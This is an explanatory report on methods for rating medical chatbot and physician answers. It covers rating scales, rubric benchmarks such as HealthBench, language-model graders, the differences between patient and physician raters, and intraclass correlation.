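The argument for long scales is that they let people express smaller differences. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* argues that the resulting variation should in theory make scores more reliable, and that the steps between marks on a line may be closer to equal than the steps between labelled categories.

One argument against longer scales is that extra options help only if people can use them consistently. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes the problem as one of signal and noise, and cites a review that concluded that two or three options are too few and more than nine are not worthwhile. Preston and Colman, in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on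 a 101-point scale. Reliability and validity improved up to about seven categories, and ratings tended to become less consistent from one occasion to the next above ten. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* covers one analysis of patient questionnaires that favoured four to six options and another study that recommended eleven.

People given a free choice also tend to choose short scales. In *The development of a sense of control scale*, participants made their own scales for rating how much control they felt over a movement, most often with six steps. The patients interviewed in *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire* could also define their own scales, and none wanted 0 to 100, which some confused with a percentage. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms says that "having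 a precise scale does not mean people can make precise estimates."

A rough calculation shows how much a finer scale can reduce error. Rounding an opinion to the nearest step adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the step width. On a 0 to 100 range, that is 7.2 points for a five-point scale, 2.9 for a scale in tens and 0.3 for single units. Suppose a rater's judgement of an answer also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total standard deviations are 16.6, 15.3 and 15.0 points. Most of the avoidable error is gone after moving from five points to eleven, and 101 points add little further improvement. A more consistent rater would gain more from a finer scale, but a rater who became less consistent on the long scale would lose precision.

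### True and rescaled scores out of 100

A researcher can turn any five-point average into a number from 0 to 100. Since the lowest rating is 1 and there are four steps above it, the conversion is (x − 1) × 25. The diabetes clinicians in Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, gave a chatbot's answers a mean of 4.37 and clinicians' answers 3.58. These become:

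- (4.37 − 1) × 25 = 84.3
- (3.58 − 1) × 25 = 64.5

Converting the ratings to a 0 to 100 scale widens the gap from 0.79 points to almost 20 but adds no information. Raters still chose from five options, which become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The standard deviation also becomes 25 times larger, so a statistical test gives the same result. The conversion doesn't correct any unequal steps between the labels.

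The result also depends on the conversion formula. Multiplying the same ratings by 20 instead, so that 5 becomes 100%, gives 87.4 and 71.6, a gap of 15.8. The lowest possible score is then 20. Readers of a score out of 100 therefore need to know whether raters chose from 101 numbers or from five and, if five, how the researchers converted the ratings.

### Severe and lenient raters

Two raters can agree about which answers are best and still give very different scores. When Li and colleagues compared an AI audiologist with human ones, their raters agreed more on how the consultations ranked than on their exact scores. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites an estimate that differences in how people use a scale account for up to 25% of the variation in questionnaire scores. These differences can also make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is, because someone who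 always picks high numbers will seem consistent from item to item.

One remedy is to standardise scores within each rater by subtracting the rater's mean from each score and dividing the result by the rater's standard deviation. In this invented example, rater 1 has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and rater 2 has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 1, standardised | Rater 2, standardised |
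| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 20 | −1 | −1 |

The standardised scores are identical, so rater 2's severity no longer affects the result. But standardising also removes the information that rater 1 thought all three answers good and rater 2 thought two of them poor. It discards the size of the differences each rater saw as well, so a rater who found the answers nearly equal gets the same spread as one who found them far apart. Subtracting each rater's mean without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the size of those differences.

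Standardising each rater's scores is risky when raters score different material. If rater 2 received the worst answers in the study, the low mean reflects the answers, and standardising would make them look average. Studies that split the work into packages, as the German comparison did, need to assign answers at random or give raters some answers in common. Standardising is often unnecessary if every rater scores both the chatbot and the clinician on the same questions, because a rater who takes ten points off everything leaves the difference between the two unchanged.

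### Preferences

In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers and picks the better one without scoring either, so severe and lenient raters can make the same choice. The comparison can also separate two answers that would both score 5 on a five-point scale.

A preference shows which answer a rater thinks is better, but not how good either answer is. A rater who finds both answers cold still has to pick one. If Ayers and colleagues had collected only preferences, they would have missed that most of the chatbot's answers fell short of "empathetic". A simple choice also doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of chatbots. Ranking 28 chatbots by comparing every pair would take 378 choices for each question.

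Majority voting can make a preference look stronger. In *Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (2024), three men who had had surgery for prostate cancer chose the more empathetic of two replies to each of 70 questions. ChatGPT won the majority vote on 72.85% of the questions. But if three people each picked ChatGPT's reply 66% of the time, independently, it would win the majority vote on 73% of questions. The three patients agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The result suggests that they leaned towards ChatGPT overall, but it is poor evidence about which reply was more empathetic on any particular question.

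### Checklists and HealthBench

A rater using a checklist, or rubric, decides whether an answer meets each of many narrow criteria instead of making one broad judgement. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the criteria describe what the next reply should contain or avoid. Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Each criterion is worth from +10 points for the most valuable content to −10 for the most harmful. In the large subset that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI Overviews, about 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid.

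Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, explain the scoring. The points for all the criteria that a reply meets, including negative ones, are divided by the total of the positive points available. For the man with blood in his stool, an invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises him to see a doctor soon for tests | +10 | Met | Not met |
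| Asks about his age, weight and medicines | +6 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses words that a layperson would understand | +4 | Met | Met |
| Tells him it is only piles and he need not see anyone | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 14/20 = 70% | −4/20 = −20% |

A model's overall score is the average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero. Reply A's 70% depends on which criteria the physicians thought of and how they weighted them, and nobody gave it as an overall rating of the reply. Percentages can therefore be compared between models on the same questions, but not with percentages from another test.

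The overall percentage also measures more than communication, because HealthBench sorts its criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes communication quality as whether a reply is clear, well structured, suitably technical and easy for its reader to understand. Asking the user for missing information counts towards context awareness, and signalling uncertainty counts towards accuracy. The description does not mention responding to emotion or involving the patient in decisions. A model could therefore do very well on this axis and still neglect much of the Kalamazoo list.

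### How far physicians agree on the criteria

OpenAI used a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade replies in HealthBench. A physician spending half a minute on each criterion would need about 400 hours to mark one model's replies to the whole test. To test the grader, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether replies met 34 consensus criteria, which are worded generally enough to apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians had judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

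Simple agreement can overstate how well a grader performs here. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which scores a grader separately on finding the "met" and "not met" cases and averages the two. Always answering "met" scores only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

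On these criteria, the grader therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. But the 34 consensus criteria make up only 15% of the criteria in the subset that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. The other 85% were written for particular conversations, and OpenAI's set of verdicts does not test the grader on them. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians apply such conversation-specific criteria to replies in a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51, so the narrow wording did not eliminate disagreement.

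Some of the disagreement between physicians comes from the conversations they rate. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, so physicians seem able to agree on what makes a good reply to such questions. Test designers could reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing details, but real patients leave things out, and how a chatbot responds to that is part of how well it communicates.

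Rating an answer in parts also works better for some qualities than for others. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians judge single sentences instead of whole answers, agreement on a kappa-type measure rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for correctness but fell from 0.71 to 0.32 for relevance. A sentence can be wrong by itself, but its relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Empathy probably behaves more like relevance. A checklist can record that a reply acknowledged the man's fear of cancer, yet a reader may find the acknowledgement hollow if the next paragraph doesn't address that fear.

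### MedPI and simulated patients

HealthBench grades one reply at the end of a conversation that already exists. In *MedPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) had nine language models each conduct whole consultations with 366 simulated patients, 7,097 conversations in total. Another language model played each patient, using an invented medical record and an estimate of 27 emotions that changed after each of the doctor's messages. The median conversation had 13 messages.

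Models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family then judged the transcripts. For each category, the judge first generated a discussion among imaginary experts with differing views. A separate step used that discussion and the transcript to score each relevant dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). The 105 dimensions cover diagnosis, safety and treatment as well as communication, though some apply only to certain kinds of visit. The scale has no midpoint, so each score had to place the behaviour on one side of competent or the other.

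Fajardo and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 4 but report the results as percentages, which are easy to misread because a 3 becomes 67%. GPT-5's averages of 60% to 70% for core medical competence and patient safety correspond to scores between 2.8 and 3.1. They treat a 3 as competent, so these results are better than they look, although an average near 3 can include some dimensions with a 1.

Scores on separate dimensions are more informative than the averages. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, led in every broad area except communication skills. Along with Grok-4, they scored 20% or less for managing their questions, pacing the conversation and being concise. A patient would notice a doctor asking six questions at once, but a panel rating single written answers can't observe this.

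No human took part in these conversations or scored them. Fajardo and colleagues say they do not know how closely their judges' scores match those of medical experts on the 105 dimensions. They also warn that Gemini judges may favour Gemini models, and the study cannot rule out that this bias contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro having the fewest very low scores. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a guide to current chatbots.

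### What a model grader can replace

A model grader can do much of the repetitive work of applying criteria that people have already written and tested, and it does this better when the criteria are specific. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared automated scores for health assistants with those of six clinical experts. Replacing broad principles with yes-or-no criteria raised the intraclass correlation, where 1 means full agreement, from 0.291 to 0.876. Agreement is lower on vaguer tasks, even among clinicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites MedHELM, a broad medical test in which a jury of language models agreed with clinicians at 0.47 and clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that the jury's figure was higher because models are more consistent than people, not because they judge better.

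Automated scoring is also more dependable for ranking chatbots than for judging a single answer. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compared 28 systems on 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. The best automated measure of whether a system answered the question scored how similar its answers were to answers written by clinicians. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the human ranking, so about 78% of pairs of systems came in the same order in both. When the measure used extracts from the hospital notes instead, its correlation with the human ranking was negative, so people still had to write the reference answers.

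Changing the grader can change the scores. When *MeditronFO* used a grader other than OpenAI's, one model scored 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but higher on the full test. No single correction would make the two graders' scores comparable, so a ranking is fair only if the same grader marked every model.

A grader also can't make up for a poor checklist. Hisada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated. A reply that invents a dangerous dose may lose no points if no criterion mentions doses. A criterion can also be right in one country and wrong in another, for example if it rewards giving a foreign emergency number. When Hisada and colleagues compared machine-translated criteria with ones that physicians had adapted for Japan, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, against 7.3% from the grader's own inconsistency.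 The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed, so someone looking only at the ranking would have missed these differences.

A grader tested against physicians also cannot replace patient raters. A high macro F1 means that its verdicts closely match the physicians' verdicts, so they also reflect any beliefs physicians share about what patients find clear or comforting. Researchers have to ask patients to find out whether those beliefs are right.

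## Physicians, patients and bystanders as raters

Physicians and patients can notice different things in the same reply. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, give the example of a patient with a history of breast cancer who complained of persistent back pain. The chatbot attributed the pain to the muscles and joints, whereas an oncologist would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A patient might find the chatbot's reply clear and comforting and give it a high score, since nothing in it shows that a possible cause was left out.

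### What each kind of rater can know

Physicians are best placed to judge omissions and risks. In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, three clinicians scored 85 exchanges between patients and a chatbot called MedEduChat on a scale from 1 to 3. The safety score, which covered misleading information, failure to mention urgent care and inappropriate reassurance, averaged 2.7. The clinicians also had a summary of each patient's medical record, which they needed to judge how well the chatbot had tailored its answers to the patient and whether it had ignored anything important in the patient's history. Tailoring scored 2.3, the lowest of their ratings of the answers.

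Medical training does not guarantee that a rater will spot errors. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared physicians' and chatbot answers about medication, had a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert read the same 70 chatbot answers. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of them, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Each thought the physicians' answers were better in at least 97% of cases. A study with only one of these evaluators would have reached the same conclusion about which answers were better, but its estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong would have depended on the evaluator.

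Patients know whether they understood an answer and whether it made them feel heard, while a physician can only guess. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han et al., 2026), GPT-4o mini summarised the notes of 50 patients in a children's cardiac intensive care unit. Two cardiologists and two parents of other children with heart conditions read each summary. The cardiologists had to predict how helpful it would be for a patient's family, and their average rating was 2.97 out of 4. The parents reported their own reactions in three questions about helpfulness, with averages between 3.25 and 3.36. They were more comfortable with language models to begin with, which may have raised their scores.

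Lay people without the illness often stand in for patients because they are easier to recruit. Researchers who study doctors call them analogue patients and ask them to watch a consultation while imagining themselves in the patient's place. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, a systematic review, concluded that their perceptions largely overlap with those of real patients and are less prone to ceiling effects. It also warned that researchers may need to match analogue patients to real ones by age and gender, and that analogue patients can't show how a long relationship with a doctor affects a patient's judgement.

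### Participants and observers

Raters also differ in whether they took part in the exchange. A participant rater scores their own exchange, as a patient does when filling in a form after an appointment. An observer rater scores someone else's exchange from a transcript, a recording or a written answer. Someone with cancer who scores a reply to a stranger's question is therefore both a patient and an observer. Most patients who have rated chatbots in published comparisons were observers.

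Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, compared patients' and physicians' ratings of the same 56 appointments with family doctors in England. Straight after the appointment, patients answered seven questions, such as whether the doctor had listened and given them enough time. Four physicians with experience of teaching communication later scored videos of the appointments on 12 aspects of communication. The correlation between the patients' scores and the physicians' average was only 0.29. Correcting for disagreement among the four physicians raises it to 0.33, so that disagreement is not the main reason it is low. The correlation might be even lower in ordinary practice, because Burt and colleagues deliberately included the consultations with the lowest patient scores, which widened the range of scores.

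When physicians and patients disagreed, the patient usually gave the higher score. Patients gave at least 75 out of 100 to 15 of the 18 consultations that the physicians scored highest, but also to 8 of the 19 that the physicians scored lowest. The most common patient score was 100.

Burt and colleagues suggest that some patients may be reluctant to criticise their doctor. If patients are more reluctant to criticise a doctor they depend on than a chatbot, a comparison based on patients' scores would be biased in the doctor's favour. Burt and colleagues also argue that patients and trained raters assess related but distinct things. The trained raters judged whether the doctor followed good practice, while the patients reported how the consultation had affected them and also knew about earlier visits that weren't filmed.

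### Physicians and patients rate the same cancer answers

A research team in Toronto had both physicians and patients rate many of the same written answers. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) compared physicians' replies to 200 cancer questions on r/AskDocs, the forum that Ayers and colleagues used, with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Six physicians specialising in radiation oncology, medical oncology or palliative care, all of them coauthors, worked in two teams of three and scored the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Claude scored highest for empathy, at 3.62, compared with 2.43 for the forum's physicians.

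Chen and colleagues named the lack of patient raters as a limitation. In their next study, *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*), the team surveyed 45 people with current or past cancer. They used 100 of the original 200 questions, choosing ones that mentioned a cancer diagnosis and gave clinical details. Each person rated four answers to each of ten randomly assigned questions. The physician panel had already scored two of the four, the physician's and the early Claude's.

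The physicians' published averages cover all 200 questions, so the fair comparison uses only the 100 that patients also saw:

| Raters | Questions | Physicians' answers | Early Claude's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oncology physicians | All 200 | 2.43 | 3.62 |
| Oncology physicians | The 100 shown to patients | 2.24 | 3.51 |
| People with cancer | The same 100 | 2.01 | 3.35 |

The patient raters scored both sets of answers lower than the physician raters did, but the gap between Claude and the forum's physicians was almost the same in both panels, at 1.34 points for the patients and 1.27 for the physicians. The two panels' scores for individual answers were only moderately correlated. The physician panel was therefore a good guide to how patients would compare the two sources overall, but a poorer guide to which replies they would find empathetic.

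Chen and colleagues suggest that patients and physicians may value different parts of a message, which could explain the patients' lower scores. The contrast with the other answers they read could also explain them. The patients saw the early Claude's answers alongside two sets from a newer version, one of which averaged 4.11, while the physicians compared them with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There were also so few physicians that one generous scorer could account for much of the difference of about 0.2 points.

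The 4.11 should also be read with some caution. To get those answers, the researchers prompted Claude first to pick out words in the question that expressed emotion and then to write a reply high in "emotional empathy and cognitive empathy". The supplement to the survey by Chen and colleagues shows that the prompt defined these terms in almost the same words as the patients' instructions. Claude therefore had a description of what the raters would be looking for, which the forum's physicians did not have.

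The team had planned to recruit 200 people but stopped at 45, after an interim analysis found a large difference between the chatbot's and the physicians' scores. Stopping early for this reason tends to exaggerate a difference, but it probably doesn't account for all of one this large. The sample is a more serious limitation, because 32 of the 45 people were over 65, 33 were male, 40 were white, and most had university degrees. A different patient panel reached a similar result in the German comparison based on an online advice platform. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.70.

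Patients and physicians can also agree about which of several AI systems is best. For *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked German patient organisations for the 20 most important questions about each of four rheumatic diseases, including lupus. They put all 80 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search's AI-generated overview. Five patients with each disease and a panel of five rheumatologists ranked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Gemini came first in 59% of the patients' rankings and 63% of the rheumatologists', while Google Search came last in 55% and 57%.

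Google gave no answer to 8 of the 80 questions, and Kremer and colleagues counted each of these as a last place, so part of the agreement about Google was automatic. The agreement about Gemini does not have this problem. However, individual raters within each panel often disagreed, so although the panels had similar overall preferences, a particular patient and a particular rheumatologist would not necessarily choose the same answer. The study included no answers written by clinicians, so it can't show whether either panel would have preferred them.

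### When patients want a decision

In the study by Bai and colleagues, the oncologists and patients who rated the answers reached opposite conclusions about empathy. Seventeen oncologists in China supplied 4,257 records of text consultations with their patients, and the researchers had GPT-4 answer the same patient messages. They divided the records into 2,364 in which patients wanted something explained, such as a symptom or scan result, and 1,893 in which they wanted help with a treatment decision. The raters were three other oncologists and 20 people undergoing cancer treatment who had previously messaged oncologists themselves.

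For explanations, the patient panel saw little difference. It rated 77.5% of the physicians' answers and 77.6% of the chatbot's as at least moderately trustworthy. For decisions, the figures were 93.3% for the physicians and 50.7% for the chatbot. Both panels also scored empathy from 1 to 5, and the published counts give these averages:

| Type of request | Source of answer | Oncologists' score | Patients' score |
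| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Physicians | 2.48 | 3.70 |
| Explanation | Chatbot | 4.01 | 3.64 |
| Decision | Physicians | 3.13 | 3.94 |
| Decision | Chatbot | 3.43 | 2.56 |

Bai and colleagues think that the oncologists gave the chatbot credit for adding words of comfort, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups, while patients struggled to find the main point in its long answers. That would not explain why patients marked it down so much more for decisions than for explanations. Patients may also have rated it lower because it knew less about each case. People often leave out their history when they write to their own doctor, so the doctor could take earlier chemotherapy into account while the chatbot gave general advice about poor appetite. Even patients reading a stranger's exchange could probably tell which reply came from someone who knew the case.

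The oncologists judged 98.0% of the physicians' answers about decisions and 96.9% of the chatbot's to be fully accurate, so mistakes they could see can't explain much of the difference in trust. The editing of the answers may have contributed. To hide which answers came from the chatbot, the researchers deleted its disclaimers and its recommendations to seek professional advice. But "discuss this with your oncologist" is useful advice in an answer about whether to change treatment, and without it the chatbot may have seemed overconfident or incomplete. Each patient also volunteered to judge about 425 records, with two sets of answers for each, so fatigue and habit could easily have affected the ratings.

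*Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, a smaller study, found a similar pattern. Patients scored ChatGPT and gastroenterologists almost equally overall (4.37 and 4.43 out of 5) but preferred the gastroenterologists' answers about treatment (4.54 versus 4.21). Their comments suggested they liked the shorter, more focused replies. Of four comparisons, only the one on treatment was significant (p = 0.04), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Together with the much larger difference in the Chinese study, it is still a reason to report results for explanations and treatment decisions separately.

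### What satisfies lay raters

Lay panels often rate satisfaction because doing so requires no medical knowledge. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) used 59 messages that patients had sent through Stanford's electronic health records. Six clinicians scored replies to these messages for information quality and empathy, and 30 volunteers from a research registry scored how satisfied they were with the replies. On average, the volunteers gave 3.96 out of 5 to replies from a version of GPT and 3.05 to the original clinician replies.

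Kim and colleagues also reported that satisfaction did not necessarily follow the clinicians' judgement of quality. The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's replies about cardiology, while the clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest for quality and empathy. However, the volunteers' averages for cardiology and endocrinology were 4.09 and 4.00, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the difference is well within the margin of error. The two panels also answered different questions. Even if their rankings really differed, we could not tell whether the raters or the questions were the reason.

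Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, looked more closely at what lay satisfaction consists of. They showed 191 US caregivers of children GPT-4o's answers to questions about common childhood infections. The researchers removed rating items that need medical expertise, such as whether an answer follows clinical guidelines or could cause harm. Participants first said how important each of the remaining eight qualities was to them. Each participant then scored six answers on those qualities and on overall satisfaction, giving 1,146 evaluations.

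A statistical model estimated how strongly each quality was associated with overall satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. The odds ratio for usefulness was 2.53, meaning that one extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction score by about two and a half.

| Quality | Odds ratio for overall satisfaction |
| --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 |
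| Accuracy | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 |
| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 |

Beforehand, more than 80% of the caregivers had rated accuracy and credibility as highly important, and nearly half had given empathy low importance. Huang and colleagues point out that this order differs from the model's. The caregivers may still have been right about their own priorities. Most of the answers seemed accurate to them, so the model could not show how they would react to a plainly wrong one. The margins of error for usefulness and accuracy also overlap. Because each person gave all nine scores to an answer at once, a halo effect could have raised them all.

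"Accuracy" on this form meant only that an answer seemed correct. Caregivers agreed more about accuracy than about any other quality, though they were least able to check it. They could all accept an answer with an error that only a pediatrician would notice.

Their written comments are more informative about tone and usefulness. They are the better judges of both, because a physician rating an answer for empathy or completeness would have to guess how they would react. People praised an answer's warm or natural tone in 118 comments, called one too cold in 77 and too empathetic in 37. Eighteen participants rejected any show of empathy from an AI, for instance because it seemed insincere or made the information less believable. Many complained that an answer lacked detail, but often they wanted one specific thing, such as how long to wait before taking the child to a doctor. Some welcomed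 a disclaimer in an answer about dosage but found the same warning patronising next to basic facts.

### Patients rating texts about their own care

In all of these chatbot studies, the raters read about someone else's health. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) instead gave 129 emergency eye patients in Croatia two explanations of the visit they had just had. The treating doctor wrote one as a routine discharge note, and GPT-5 wrote the other from a summary of that note. The researchers used the same layout for both, aimed for 130 to 150 words in each and randomised which one the patient read first.

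The patients gave GPT-5's texts 3.97 for empathy and the doctors' 4.30. They scored the two almost equally for clarity, trust, usefulness and intention to follow the advice. When asked to choose, 47 preferred the doctor's text, 43 preferred GPT-5's and 39 had no preference.

Unlike an observer, these patients knew what had worried them when they arrived. The empathy score averaged three items: the tone of the text, whether the patient felt understood and whether the text addressed their concerns. A doctor who had heard a patient say they were afraid of going blind could respond to that fear. GPT-5 received only the diagnosis, treatment, warning signs and follow-up plans, with instructions to add nothing and leave out closing remarks. Its lower score therefore reflects the information and instructions it had as much as its ability to write with empathy. The patients may also have recognised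 their doctor's way of speaking, although nobody told them who had written which text.

The Toronto and Croatian studies differ in several ways besides whose case the raters were reading about, so they don't establish that people prefer chatbots when reading about strangers and doctors when reading about themselves. The Toronto physicians were volunteers writing short replies to strangers online, while the Croatian doctors had examined the patients they were writing about. The Croatian texts were also similar in length, while in the Toronto study the early Claude's answers were about twice as long as the physicians'. A direct test would show each patient an answer about their own case, show them the same answer as a stranger would see it, and compare their scores with an observer's.

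### Averaging, separating or dividing the items

A researcher with scores from both patients and physicians has to decide whether to combine them. A combined score is useful to a hospital that can buy only one of two chatbots, and publishing the weights is more open than letting managers favour whichever panel they like. If both panels capture part of the same underlying quality, averaging their scores also cancels out some of the individual raters' errors. Some results fit this view. Patients and rheumatologists favoured the same system, and in the dental study by Pfeiffer-Grötz and colleagues, patients' empathy scores correlated with dentists' quality scores, although much of the correlation came from the difference between ChatGPT and the dentists.

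Averaging scores is easiest to justify within one panel. Burt and colleagues simulated 100 doctors whose patients gave very inconsistent scores. A single patient's score for each doctor correlated only weakly with the trained raters' scores, but the average of 30 patients' scores correlated with them at 0.97. The simulation assumed that doctors who communicate well never get the lowest scores from patients, so it illustrates what averaging can do but doesn't show that real patients score this way.

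An average across panels may not reflect the view of any one panel. In the study by Bai and colleagues, weighting the panels equally gives the chatbot's explanations an empathy score of 3.83 and the physicians' explanations 3.09, although the patients saw almost no difference between them. For decisions, the combined scores are 3.00 for the chatbot and 3.53 for the physicians, although the oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic.

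Patients can give higher scores than doctors on one question and lower scores on another, so a single correction for generous or harsh panels won't work either. Röttele, Schlett and colleagues (2021), in *Variance components of ratings of physician-patient communication*, compared how 32 family doctors in Germany rated their own communication with how 252 of their patients rated it. The doctors gave themselves higher scores than the patients did for sharing decisions, but the patients gave higher scores for open communication and satisfaction. This pattern accounted for 32.7% of the variation in scores, while consistent differences between doctors accounted for 1%. A reader could therefore learn very little from an average of these scores about which doctor communicates best. However, the doctors were judging themselves, and two groups and three measures are too few to estimate the percentages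 precisely.

A combined score also lets high ratings in one area offset dangerous failures in another. A reply that misses a spreading cancer should fail even if patients liked its kind tone. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with lower agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm.

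Giving the panels different items avoids asking people about things they can't know. Kremer and colleagues had only the rheumatologists score medical correctness and only the patients score trustworthiness. But as in the portal-message study, if the panels disagree, nobody can tell whether the raters or the questions are responsible. Kremer and colleagues also had both panels score empathy and comprehensibility, so those ratings can be compared directly. Physicians' guesses about whether patients will understand an answer are worth collecting because many studies use only physicians as raters, and comparing the guesses with patients' own ratings shows how far the guesses can be trusted.

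It is probably best to divide the items by what each group can judge, keep a few in common and report each panel's scores separately. Anyone who needs a single decision can use the physicians' safety scores as a minimum standard and the patients' scores to choose between the options that meet it. In the Chinese study, the oncologists considered at least 95% of each source's answers safe for every type of request. If that were safe enough, the patients' scores would favour the physicians for treatment decisions and show little difference between the two sources for explanations. Neither panel's ratings can establish whether 95% is enough, so someone would still have to decide that.

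## Measuring agreement between raters

Whoever sits on a panel, its members will sometimes give the same answer very different scores. One physician might score a reply 75 out of 100 for empathy and another 50. The second may be a harsh marker, may dislike something about this particular reply, or may have read it at the end of a long shift. Statisticians separate these causes by treating every score as a sum of four parts:

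score = overall mean + response effect + rater severity + residual

The overall mean is the average score across all answers and raters. The response effect is how far raters in general place an answer above or below that mean. Rater severity is how far one rater's scores tend to be above or below other raters' scores. The residual is what remains, including the rater's personal reaction to the answer and passing influences such as tiredness. Researchers can't separate those two unless raters score the same answer twice.

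If the overall mean is 60, the chatbot's answer is 9 points better than average, the rater marks 7 points low and the residual is +13, the score is 60 + 9 − 7 + 13 = 75.

### The intraclass correlation

The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variances are convenient here because they add up when the parts are independent. Suppose the variance is 81 for responses, 49 for rater severity and 170 for residuals, giving standard deviations of 9, 7 and about 13 points. These invented numbers resemble those from the diabetes clinicians in the study by Guo and colleagues.

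The total variance is 300. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of it that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = 81 / (81 + 49 + 170) = 0.27

An ICC of 0.27 means that 27% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and the rest comes from who scored them and how those raters reacted. The ICC would be 0.50 if these two parts were equal.

Nobody observes these variances directly. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive them step by step from a table with one row per answer and one column per rater. The calculation uses mean squares, which measure how much the row averages, the column averages and the leftover scores vary. Each mean square is scaled so that it would equal the residual variance if nothing but residual noise were at work. With 100 answers and three raters, the example should produce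 mean squares of about 413 for answers, 5,070 for raters and 170 for the residual. Working backwards:

- Response variance: (413 − 170) / 3 raters = 81
- Rater variance: (5,070 − 170) / 100 answers = 49
- Residual variance: 170

### Absolute agreement and consistency

Whether to include the 49 for rater severity in the calculation depends on how the scores will be used. A hospital that releases a chatbot only if its answers score at least 70 needs to know whether another rater would give the same score. A severe rater could fail a good chatbot, so severity counts as error, and the right coefficient is the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.27.

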